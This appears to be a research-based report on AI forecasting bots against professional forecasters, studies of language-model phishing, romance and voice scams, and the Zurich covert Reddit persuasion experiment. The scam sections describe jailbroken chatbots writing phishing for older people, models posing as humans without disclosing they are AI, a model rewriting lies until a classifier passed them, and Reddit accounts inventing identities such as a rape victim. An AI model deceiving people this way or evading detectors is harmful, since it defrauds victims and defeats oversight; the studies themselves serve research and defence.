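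New human forecasts would let the institute compare people and current systems on the same questions without extrapolating from 2024. Good Judgment expects the improvement to be temporary, because the new human score will start to go out of date as soon as the round ends. It wants a continuing contest instead, in which superforecasters can work together and update their forecasts, and the questions come from people with real decisions to make.

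## Forecasting bots against Metaculus professionals

The superforecasters' answers on ForecastBench date from 2024, but the platform Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Their scores therefore don't need to be adjusted for difficulty. A bot is a program that uses one or more language models to research a question and submit a forecast without human help.

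### Two teams, the same questions

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of them, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Metaculus picked the Pros' questions at random from each week's batch. Sixty-three were yes-or-no questions, 27 asked for a number, and nine were multiple choice. One asked for the average US price of gasoline in April.

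The Pros had three days to forecast each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, while the bots had only the last hour and a half of that time. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts to stop bots from copying them, though a bot with web search might still find a market price elsewhere.

All ten Pros were on the human team. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that scored best on the questions the Pros did not answer. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. On multiple-choice questions, Metaculus took the median for each option and rescaled the medians to add up to 100%. On numeric questions, it averaged the members' probability distributions.

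The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(*b* / *h*)

where *b* is the bot team's probability and *h* is the human team's. Suppose the bots say 60% and the Pros say 50%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.50) = 18.2. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = −22.3. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative average means that the Pros did better.

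### From a clear loss to a near tie

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

(The summer interval is an approximation that follows from the p-value.)

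A score of −20.0 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability than the Pros to what happened, and a score of −0.26 means about a quarter of one percent less. The intervals for the first four seasons are so wide that the bots' true level could have been −15 throughout, even though their scores seem to get worse. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be due to chance.

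Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, so it is no evidence of a human lead. Like the near tie on ForecastBench, it isn't evidence of equality either, because the interval is consistent with either team being ahead by about six points. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is wider. The change from spring to summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

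The contest had 99 shared questions, too few to settle whether bots or professionals forecast better. If scores varied from question to question as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need roughly 600 to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of two points.

The average score can also hide a difference in style. In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. More cautious forecasts by the bots could produce this pattern. In a hypothetical example, the Pros give an event a 97% chance and the bots give it 93%. The Pros gain about four points on the bots each time the event happens but lose about 85 each time it doesn't, so one loss cancels about 20 wins.

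Alexander quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from randomness that nobody can foresee. A tie roughly fits that prediction, but bots that are going to surpass people would also match them first. Alexander expects the next year or two to show whether bots stay level or pull ahead.

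### Whether choosing the top ten bots favors them

The bot team contains ten of the 274 bots that competed in summer. Metaculus did not choose them by their scores on the Pros' questions. Choosing them that way would have given the team an unfair advantage, because it would have included bots that were merely lucky on those questions.

Choosing the bots on separate questions largely prevents this, and it changed who made the team in the spring. Cassi's bot and one called jonahSingerbot finished in the tournament's overall top ten but missed the team because their scores on the questions not shared with the Pros were too low. They ranked fourth and sixth among bots on the shared questions, and would have made the team if those questions had counted toward selection.

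The comparison may still favor the bots. If one question about oil prices went to the bots alone and another went to both sides, a bot that happened to expect high prices could do well on both. Metaculus also chose the bots by their performance that season but the Pros by their earlier records, so someone who needed forecasts in January couldn't have known which ten bots to use.

A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer, about as badly as the top bots did in 2024. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, a single top bot did somewhat worse, and teams of 30 or more were clearly worse. The median of all the bots mostly reflects weak ones, so the near tie applies to a small group of the best bots.

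Individual rankings are more favorable to the Pros than the team comparison is. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. In spring, nine Pros had beaten every bot. These rankings are noisier than the team comparison because, with so many competitors, some will place too high or too low by luck. The Pros also read each other's forecasts before finalizing their own, so each had some of the benefit of a team, while the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts or each other's. This may explain why combining forecasts helped the bots more.

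The bots' performance may also depend on the type of question. In spring, the bot team scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions and −5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but beat the Pros by 3.5 points on numeric ones. Those samples are small, and bots have a technical advantage on some numeric questions. If the answer has to be a whole number, a bot can submit a distribution with a spike at every whole number and nothing in between, while a person has to draw a smooth curve on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

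### The open Metaculus Cup

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, an open contest popular with human forecasters. People took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On August 20, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places. A bot called laertes was first with 661 points, ahead of a human forecaster with 621 (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Alexander reports that in July, Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning.

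De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results. The Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck plays a large part. When Alexander checked the summer standings in July, only two of the people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped from the top ten to about 40th.

A high rank among all entrants is also less impressive than it sounds, because most people answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results of bots that Metaculus itself entered:

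| Cup | Rank among all entrants | Rank among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The bot in the spring Cup ranked in the top 3% overall but in the bottom half of serious participants. A bot can answer every question with almost no effort, so it can easily outrank hundreds of people who lost interest.

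This objection doesn't apply to the top bots, which outscored the committed forecasters as well. But those forecasters are volunteers, and some of the best may have stayed away, since the fall 2026 Cup offers only $5,000 in prizes for four months of work. The Cup is good evidence that leading bots are better than most keen amateurs, but the smaller private contest is better for comparing them with professionals.

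### Where the improvement came from

De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close, mainly because of their speed. A model can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

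Speed also lets bots make more use of base rates. A person forecasting whether a government will fall could look up how often similar governments have fallen, but finding dozens of comparable cases takes time, so people often rely on judgment. A bot can do this search for almost every part of a question. De Neufville now thinks hard-to-quantify judgment matters less in forecasting than it once seemed to.

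This explanation is plausible, but the only direct test of whether research improves bots' forecasts was inconclusive. In spring, Metaculus ran 11 bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools or none. The bot with the news service AskNews scored higher than the one with no research, but the uncertainty intervals for their scores overlapped. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and newer models may make better use of what they find.

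The evidence that better models help is stronger. Metaculus runs dozens of simple bots that differ mainly in the model they use. Each searches for news, then follows a prompt of about 30 lines to state the time remaining, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario leading to each possible outcome. The prompt also includes advice to give extra weight to the status quo. Each bot makes five forecasts and combines them. In eight pairs, both bots used the same model, but one had it reason for longer. That bot scored higher in every pair. If extra reasoning made no difference, this would happen once in 256 tries.

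Scaffolds also seem to matter more than they used to. The best of Metaculus's simple bots came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 in the fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concludes that the choice of scaffold matters much more when everyone uses a leading model. An older Metaculus analysis, which Alexander cites, estimated that a good scaffold was worth nine months of progress in the underlying models. Some people in the field told Alexander that this estimate was too low.

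Part of the apparent value of scaffolds may come from newer models. The best simple bot in spring used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and Metaculus kept its bots unchanged all season. Other developers could upgrade theirs, and nine of the ten best-placed developers who answered a survey had used the newer GPT-5.4. A fair test would run the same model in a simple bot and an elaborate one.

The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several searches in parallel, took screenshots of the pages that would be used to resolve each question, and combined several forecasts, according to its developer. It is unclear which of these steps helped. Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots against their scores, and none was clearly related to performance once it corrected for the number of tests. Money doesn't seem to have been decisive, since hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots.

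### Remaining mistakes and untested questions

Some of the bots' mistakes look easy to fix. De Neufville notes that they can't read some web pages that people can, especially those that rely on JavaScript. Bots also sometimes make more basic mistakes, such as misapplying probability, putting too much confidence in their own reasoning or missing a connection that another forecaster would notice. Bot makers also told Metaculus that misreading a question's exact terms could lead to disastrous scores. For example, a bot that correctly predicts a minister will announce a resignation can still score very badly if the question requires the minister to have left office.

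The tournaments also leave out many questions that people need answered. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new kinds of geopolitical crisis and emerging risks on which there is little data. A bot that relies on base rates might do worse on these because it would have few past cases to count. People might also do worse, and nobody has compared them with bots on such questions.

The spring comparison of Pros and bots on Metaculus also left out conditional forecasts, such as whether traffic will fall if a city builds a tram line.

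Conditional forecasts are hard to score because if the city never builds the tram, there is no outcome to check the forecast against. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead when used as advice. For example, towns that build flood barriers might have a 20% chance of flooding in the next ten years, and towns that don't might have a 5% chance. The barriers work, but only towns on dangerous rivers build them. A council that treated the difference as the effect of a barrier would wrongly conclude that barriers make flooding more likely.

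Prediction markets can't easily avoid this problem, because they have to pay out on something observable. Alexander suggests that an AI forecaster could avoid it, because a user can ask it what effect the decision would have. The answer would be very useful, but the user couldn't check it against an outcome. The only reason to trust it would be the forecaster's good record on ordinary questions, and forecasting what will happen may be a different skill from judging what a decision would change.

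Questions about the distant future have a similar problem. Alexander asked two commercial systems whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave it a 7% chance and Preseen's gave it 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and the answer won't be known for 14 years.

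### Trading profits

The biggest claims for AI forecasting come from companies that sell it. The founder who described turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi was from Preseen. FutureSearch says its portfolio beat the stock market by 25%, using offsetting bets to limit the effect of market-wide price changes. Alexander believes both companies, but the article gives no trading records, and FutureSearch had let Alexander try its product. People whose bots lost money also have less reason to talk about it at a conference.

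If Preseen's account is accurate, luck is a poor explanation for the result. A trader with no edge who starts with $35 and bets at fair odds has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of reaching $2 million, whatever the strategy. Thousands of people may have tried to do the same with a bot, but probably not tens of thousands.

Even a real edge over other traders wouldn't mean the bot was more accurate than a professional forecaster. Many markets on Kalshi are small, and a person may spend hours finding a mispriced one and working out the odds, then earn only a modest sum before the price corrects. A bot can check hundreds of markets a week. The founder told Alexander that the feat couldn't be repeated, because easy money on Kalshi was limited and rival bots were now competing for it.

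Finance may also suit bots well. Preseen's bot took first place in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest about financial questions. According to Metaculus, entrants must keep updating their forecasts while a question is open. This favors a program that can run around the clock. Alexander's best guess is that bots are very slightly better than the best people at forecasting finance and very slightly worse at everything else.

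### What happens when forecasts are cheap

Bots are useful even if they never forecast better than professionals, because they are much cheaper. The forecast about colds took FutureSearch's system five minutes and cost $8. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars for such a question. A small charity could now afford a forecast for every project it considers. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, already publishes forecasts from three AI companies next to those of experts and the Metaculus community.

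The reasoning behind a forecast may be more useful than the probability. De Neufville points out that a single number is of little use to a decision-maker, who also needs to know what would make the outcome more or less likely and how the alternatives compare. A human team would take a long time to work through 20 alternatives, at great expense, but a bot can do it in an afternoon.

People may not trust these forecasts, however. When Alexander asked the same two systems about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, which Alexander supports, they gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at, and admits that this looks bad in an article about other people's reluctance to trust them. Alexander may still have been right, since neither system has a record on questions like that.

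When a bot wins money on a prediction market, other traders lose the same amount, and Alexander expects the losers to be mainly casual sports bettors. Skilled human forecasters would also lose a source of income. Outside markets, a reliable warning of where protests will break out would help hospitals prepare, but it would also help a government arrest the organizers first.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects to prediction on broader grounds, arguing that a healthy democracy needs uncertainty, a theme of McBrien, Véliz and Patja's podcast *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (2026). In *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, Next Big Idea Club's extract from her book, she warns that accurate forecasts of people's fates would bring us closer to treating them as things. Whoever makes a prediction may also have the power to make it come true, and Véliz points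 out that the easiest way to predict where someone will be tomorrow is to put them in jail.

Her historical evidence is weak. She links the fall of the Roman Republic to a growing obsession with divination, but a republic in crisis might turn to fortune-tellers without being ruined by them. Her warning about individuals is more persuasive. The Metaculus questions concern public events, such as elections and prices, so a bot's success on them is no evidence that it can predict whether a particular person will repay a loan or commit a crime. A lender could use it for that anyway, and an applicant refused because of a wrong forecast would never get the chance to disprove it.

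## Phishing and scams run with language models

Fraud is a harder test of persuasion than a quiz with a small bonus. Researchers can't steal from people to test a model, so they measure steps that come before a theft, such as whether people click a link, trust a new online friend or agree to a caller's request.

### Targeted emails from experts and models

Phishing is sending messages that appear to come from a trustworthy source to get people to open a link, reveal a password or send money. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one recipient.

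The best-known comparison of models and experts at spear phishing first appeared as a preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). For the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 people around universities, who agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups and recorded who clicked the link.

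| Email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by models | 54% |
| The same, with human corrections | 56% |

The models did as well as the experts, but each group of recipients had only about 25 people. The 95% interval for the fully automated emails runs from about 35% to 71%, so either the models or the experts could have been much more effective. The tasks also differed, because the experts wrote one email meant to suit everyone in their group, while the models looked up each recipient and wrote to them individually.

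A formatting error in 11 of the 24 expert emails makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Surprisingly, 72% of the people who got a faulty email clicked, while the other 13 emails must have drawn about five clicks, or 38%.

The time savings are clearer. Researching a person and writing them a phishing email by hand took about 34 minutes, though that figure covers only four people. Checking and correcting a model's work took under three minutes, and full automation cost about four cents per email.

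The human expert did better in a much larger experiment. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They used fairly small open models that ran on their own hardware. The expert, a senior security researcher, had the same public information as the models and spent seven minutes on each recipient.

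| Email | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard template | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalized by models | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalized by the expert | 100 | 24.2% |

The expert wrote only 100 emails, but the interval for that click rate (about 17% to 34%) is still well above the models' 10%.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization by models nearly tripled the click rate. That comparison is a little unfair because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information online, who may behave differently. About 600 employees who did have such information also got a generic email, and roughly 6% of them clicked. Among employees with public information, personalization multiplied the click rate by about 1.7.

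More information about a person didn't help the models write more effective phishing emails. Among employees with the most public information, 6.3% clicked on a personalized email, compared with more than 12% of the others. The models' emails to the employees with the most public information reused fewer specific details. A human expert may be better at choosing which details to use.

The two experiments had conflicting results on whether models match experts, but each design favored a different side. The 2024 trial compared a stronger model with experts who didn't write to people individually, while the university study compared weaker models with an expert who did. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates. Neither study used a model as capable as the best of late 2026, so it is unknown whether such a model would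 match an expert who writes to each person individually.

The survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which model-written emails that posed as internal messages worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

### A test on older volunteers

University staff and students may be harder to fool than the people fraudsters often target. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, reporters asked six major chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older people and worked with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, to test some of the emails.

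*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a test on 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, who had agreed to take part in a study about emails. They received 268 messages in total, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link.

The test had no human-written emails, so it can't show whether the chatbots did better than an ordinary scammer. It was also too small to rank the chatbots. Meta's model got eight clicks from 91 emails and OpenAI's got none from 33. But if every email had the same 4.5% chance of a click, 33 emails would get none about a fifth of the time.

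In a separate test of six models' safeguards, Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help with phishing. Each of the other four complied with 70% or more of the requests of at least one type.

One of the people who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. A click can start a fraud, but many later steps, such as the payment, must also succeed.

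### A week of friendly messages

In romance-baiting, scammers spend weeks or months befriending someone online, then steer them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language model could do the befriending.

For seven days, 22 volunteers texted with two partners they believed were human. One was a person, and the other was software built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers rated the software higher overall for trust (p = 0.007), and 46% installed the app at its request, compared with 18% at the person's request.

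Those percentages represent ten and four people, respectively. The requests also differed. The human partners suggested a puzzle game, while the model suggested a productivity app that, according to Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026), it said it had made. The researchers used different apps so that volunteers wouldn't notice the same request coming from both partners. But people may feel more obliged to try something a friend has made than a game the friend likes, so part of the gap may not be due to trust.

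The human partners worked at the university where most of the volunteers were recruited, and they had six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and, in many cases, violent bosses. The volunteers also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, so it may have earned more trust partly by keeping people talking. The result is decent evidence that a model can build trust over a week without being found out, though it is weak support for the claim that a model would beat a professional scammer.

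The researchers also interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found and befriended victims. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. None described a model running the whole befriending stage alone. They said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. They also considered the final stage too important to hand over to software. The experiment covers the most labor-intensive part of the fraud, but not the part in which victims lose their savings.

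### Scam calls

Scam calls happen in real time, and until recently each one needed a human operator. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave each of 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a call and asked whether they would do what the caller wanted. Some recordings used AI voices from six systems, and others used human voices for comparison.

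Overall, 16.5% said yes or were unsure. The share was highest, at 36.1%, for a cloned voice posing as a sister in distress. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the study, gives 32.6% for a human voice asking for a donation and 24.1% for a human voice in a story about a grandmother and the police. These figures come from different stories, so they can't be used to rank the voices. The best AI voices were rated about as persuasive as the human ones.

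Including "unsure" answers makes people look easier to fool than they may be. The call was also hypothetical, and participants could take their time judging it. Someone who believed their sister was in danger might panic and comply, or might hang up and call her.

People were not good at telling AI callers from human ones. They recognized 70.3% of the AI voices but only 24% to 46% of the human ones, for an average of 47% to 58%. They tended to suspect every caller, much like the model that accused most honest speakers of cheating. Participants who often used AI did no better than those who never used it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) likewise found that listeners mistook AI scam calls for human ones and human ones for AI.

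In an earlier experiment, reported in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), bots made live phone calls to participants playing company employees with fictitious secrets to protect. Many gave secrets away, even after warnings. The experiment had no human callers for comparison, and the participants had nothing of their own to lose. *It Really Worked!* studied calls that imitated a relative's or friend's voice, but it had 14 participants and examined how the calls felt rather than how often they would have succeeded. None of these trials compared a live AI caller with a practiced human fraudster.

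### Success per victim and cost per attempt

A language model could increase fraud by fooling a larger share of people or by making each attempt cheaper. The experiments provide much stronger evidence that it makes attempts cheaper.

The German university study gives click rates and costs for the same kind of email, which allows a rough calculation. Personalizing an email cost about $0.03 with models and took the expert seven minutes. The 2024 spear-phishing study estimates that sending an email costs $0.01, and it gives an average hourly wage of $2.25 globally and $34.55 in the US. An expert paid the global average would therefore cost about $0.27 per email (7/60 × $2.25 + $0.01).

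| Email | Cost per email | Clicks per 1,000 emails | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard template | $0.01 | 41 | $0.24 |
| Personalized by models | $0.04 | 100 | $0.40 |
| Personalized by an expert at $2.25 an hour | $0.27 | 242 | $1.13 |
| Personalized by an expert at $34.55 an hour | $4.04 | 242 | $16.70 |

The models fooled fewer than half as many people as the expert did. But each click costs about a third as much with a model as with a low-paid expert, and about a fortieth as much as with an expert on an American wage.

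Mass spam is cheaper still, so personalization matters most when a fraudster has a limited number of targets, such as the staff of one company. For 1,000 employees, replacing the template with emails personalized by the models would add 59 clicks for about $30. Cheap skilled labor would also remain attractive, because replacing the models with the expert on the lower wage would add another 142 clicks for about $230, or $1.64 each. This fits the insiders' reports that scam operations hadn't replaced their trafficked workers.

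Whether phishing is profitable depends on how much a click is worth. Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that the average payment is $136, which makes a click worth about $3.20. At that value, the American expert's emails lose money on every click, while the models' emails make a profit. But both assumptions are shaky. The 2.35% is a typical rate for legitimate online marketing, and the calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into a payment.

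Their headline estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable has the same weaknesses. It also leaves out the cost of building the system, which they put at about $16,000. With that included, a fraudster would need to target nearly 10,000 people to break even under the middle assumption about payments.

Scam calls look less profitable. According to estimates in the voice study, a human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour, while the three cheapest or most effective AI systems would earn $1 to $3. At that rate, a system would have to make calls continuously for 226 to 655 days to repay its development cost. The comparison with American wages also overstates the AI's advantage, since much of this work happens where labor is cheap or forced. Falling prices for voice models could change the result quickly, and criminals who buy a finished tool wouldn't have to pay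 for developing one.

### Reported losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 the year before, with reported losses of nearly $21 billion (HSToday, *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*). The Federal Trade Commission, which protects US consumers, received 3 million fraud reports for the same year, with reported losses of $15.9 billion, up from over $12 billion the year before. The two totals can include the same frauds, so adding them could count some losses twice.

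The 2025 FBI report was the first to give AI its own section. The FBI logged 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million (SecureWorld's *FBI*, 2026). These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses and $8.6 billion of losses overall (iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*).

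The FBI thinks the $893 million figure may be too low, with good reason, and SecureWorld calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". Victims file the complaints, and someone who has been texting with a scammer for a month usually can't tell whether a model wrote the messages. If every operation used ChatGPT as routinely as the insiders described, many romance scams would involve AI without any victim mentioning it. Americans reported $929 million in losses to confidence and romance scams in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

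Most victims also never report the fraud. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* cites an FTC estimate that Americans lost $196 billion to fraud in one year, compared with $12.5 billion reported for 2024. The estimate could be far off because it relies on law enforcement agencies' belief that only 2% to 6.7% of victims report their losses.

But the harm that AI caused could be less than $893 million. A complaint may mention AI because the fraudster was selling a fake AI trading system. Even where the fraudster did use a model, the figure counts the whole loss, including money that a human with a script would have stolen anyway. To measure AI's contribution, researchers would need to know how much the same criminals would have stolen without it.

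The FTC reports that losses to scammers who impersonate a business, an official or someone else nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, but this doesn't show that language models caused the increase. The period began before ChatGPT existed, and cryptocurrency, larger scam compounds and more willingness to report fraud could all have contributed.

Developers can see misuse of their models that victims can't. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks that used its models, and that Anthropic has described similar interventions. These reports confirm that criminals use leading commercial models, but they are less useful for measuring fraud. A count of networks doesn't show how many people lost money, and developers can't monitor people who run open models on their own computers.

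### Models that spot scams

The ability to write a convincing scam might also help a model recognize one. In the 2024 spear-phishing study, Heiding and colleagues asked two models to rate how suspicious 381 emails were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of the 363 phishing emails, including all 51 that the researchers' system had sent to participants, more than half of whom had clicked a link.

People may be better at spotting phishing than that suggests, because the researchers asked Claude to look for anything suspicious, while the recipients were just reading their email. But some of those who didn't click may have been busy rather than wary. A fairer test, which the researchers didn't run, would ask ordinary users and security staff to sort the same emails.

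Results also varied widely between models. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of a set of 51 emails, all of which Claude caught. Oddly, Claude caught all nine emails written by human experts but missed 19% of the everyday phishing emails taken from public databases.

Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails in the test, and GPT-4o flagged two. With so few emails, Claude's actual false alarm rate could be as high as 15%. At that rate, someone who gets 50 genuine emails a day would see seven or eight false warnings daily and soon learn to ignore the warnings. As with lie detectors, false alarms matter most when few messages are fraudulent.

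If the rate is low, price won't be an obstacle, because Heiding and colleagues put the cost of screening 1,000 emails at $3 to $9. Existing filters leave plenty of room for improvement. In the study by Czybik and colleagues, the German university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 phishing emails.

Romance scams are harder to detect because the conversation is friendly for weeks. Gressel and colleagues tested three automatic content filters on simulated conversations, 250 of each type. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of tax scams, 76% of online shopping scams and only one of the 250 ordinary chats. But it flagged just 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and OpenAI's filter flagged 19%, both for reasons unrelated to the scam. For example, OpenAI's filter classified a harmless joke as harassment.

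OpenAI and Google designed their filters mainly to catch abusive language, so a language model might still be able to spot the romance scams that those filters missed. Gressel and colleagues suggest looking at how a whole conversation develops, for example, whether rapid intimacy is followed by talk of investments. A detector like that could also flag real couples who discuss money, and nobody has yet measured how often it would.

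Asking whether the other party is an AI does not help. The researchers instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a person, and none disclosed that it was an AI in repeated tests.

Heiding and Lermen warn that criminals can also use the models that detect phishing, and revise a message until it passes, much as Llama 3.3 rewrote lies until a classifier labeled them truthful. They recommend verifying the sender, because a fraudulent email can have the same wording as a genuine one.

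Czybik and colleagues expect some people to click on phishing links despite filters and training, so they focus mainly on limiting the damage afterward. For example, an organization can require a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Banks can also stop suspicious payments, as the retired doctor's bank did.

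## Covert persuasion of the public and the limits placed on it

Most people in the persuasion experiments described so far knew they were taking part in research, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested models on people who didn't. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used accounts that looked like ordinary users to post model-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they can award its writer a point called a delta.

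### The Reddit experiment

The team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked:

1. A model picked out new posts that it could answer without knowing about recent events.
2. Software randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalized replies also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. "Community aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.
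3. Models drafted 16 replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winning reply, and one of the accounts posted it after a delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

| Comments | Earned a delta | 95% interval | Experienced commenters with a lower success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 98% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 96% |
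| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 75% |
| Written by people | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | – |

The models earned deltas three to six times as often as people did, but the human figure counts every direct reply to a post, including careless ones. The last column is a better comparison because it covers people who had earned at least 30 deltas before the year studied and wrote at least 30 comments during it.

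Even that comparison wasn't randomized, because people chose which posts to answer. The researchers assigned posts at random only among the three kinds of model reply. The models may have had easier posts, because the software skipped any that depended on recent news. The models also replied quickly, though they kept their lead when the researchers adjusted for timing. A bigger concern is that the analysis covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the rest were later deleted. If stubborn posters were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would make the models look more persuasive than they were. It is unclear whether the human figure also excludes deleted posts.

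Personal details made little difference. Personalized comments earned about 29 deltas and generic ones about 27, each from roughly 160 posts. In the larger experiments on political issues, personal details also added little, at most one percentage point. Training a model on successful comments didn't help either, and neither had the earlier attempt to imitate persuasive conversations.

A field test like this one removes some of the doubts about studies that use paid volunteers. The forum's members had picked the subject, nobody paid them to read the replies, and they had no researcher to please. Linch contrasts the result with a test in which OpenAI had contractors rate arguments like those on the forum. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers in that test, well below the models' rank on Reddit. The difference in setting may explain the gap, but so may the Zurich team's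 methods, since it posted only the best of 16 drafts and allowed its models to lie.

But people on r/ChangeMyView have asked to hear the other side, so the experiment avoided the problem of getting a stranger's attention. A delta can mean anything from a small concession to a complete change of mind, and the researchers didn't check whether the new opinions lasted.

### Invented identities and the reaction

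After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit let them release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed 1,532 of the comments in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026). In 43%, the model claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a traumatic experience. In 65%, it appealed to personal experience it couldn't have had. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

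Linch cares more about how easily the models lied than about their exact ranking. The lies also make the success rates harder to interpret. An argument about policing may be more persuasive when it seems to come from someone with direct experience, and the experiment didn't compare comments with and without invented identities.

Critics objected mainly that the researchers had deceived people without their consent. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, worried that members would lose the trust the forum depends on, that they are talking to people. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments. The moderators pointed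 out that they often help researchers who ask first.

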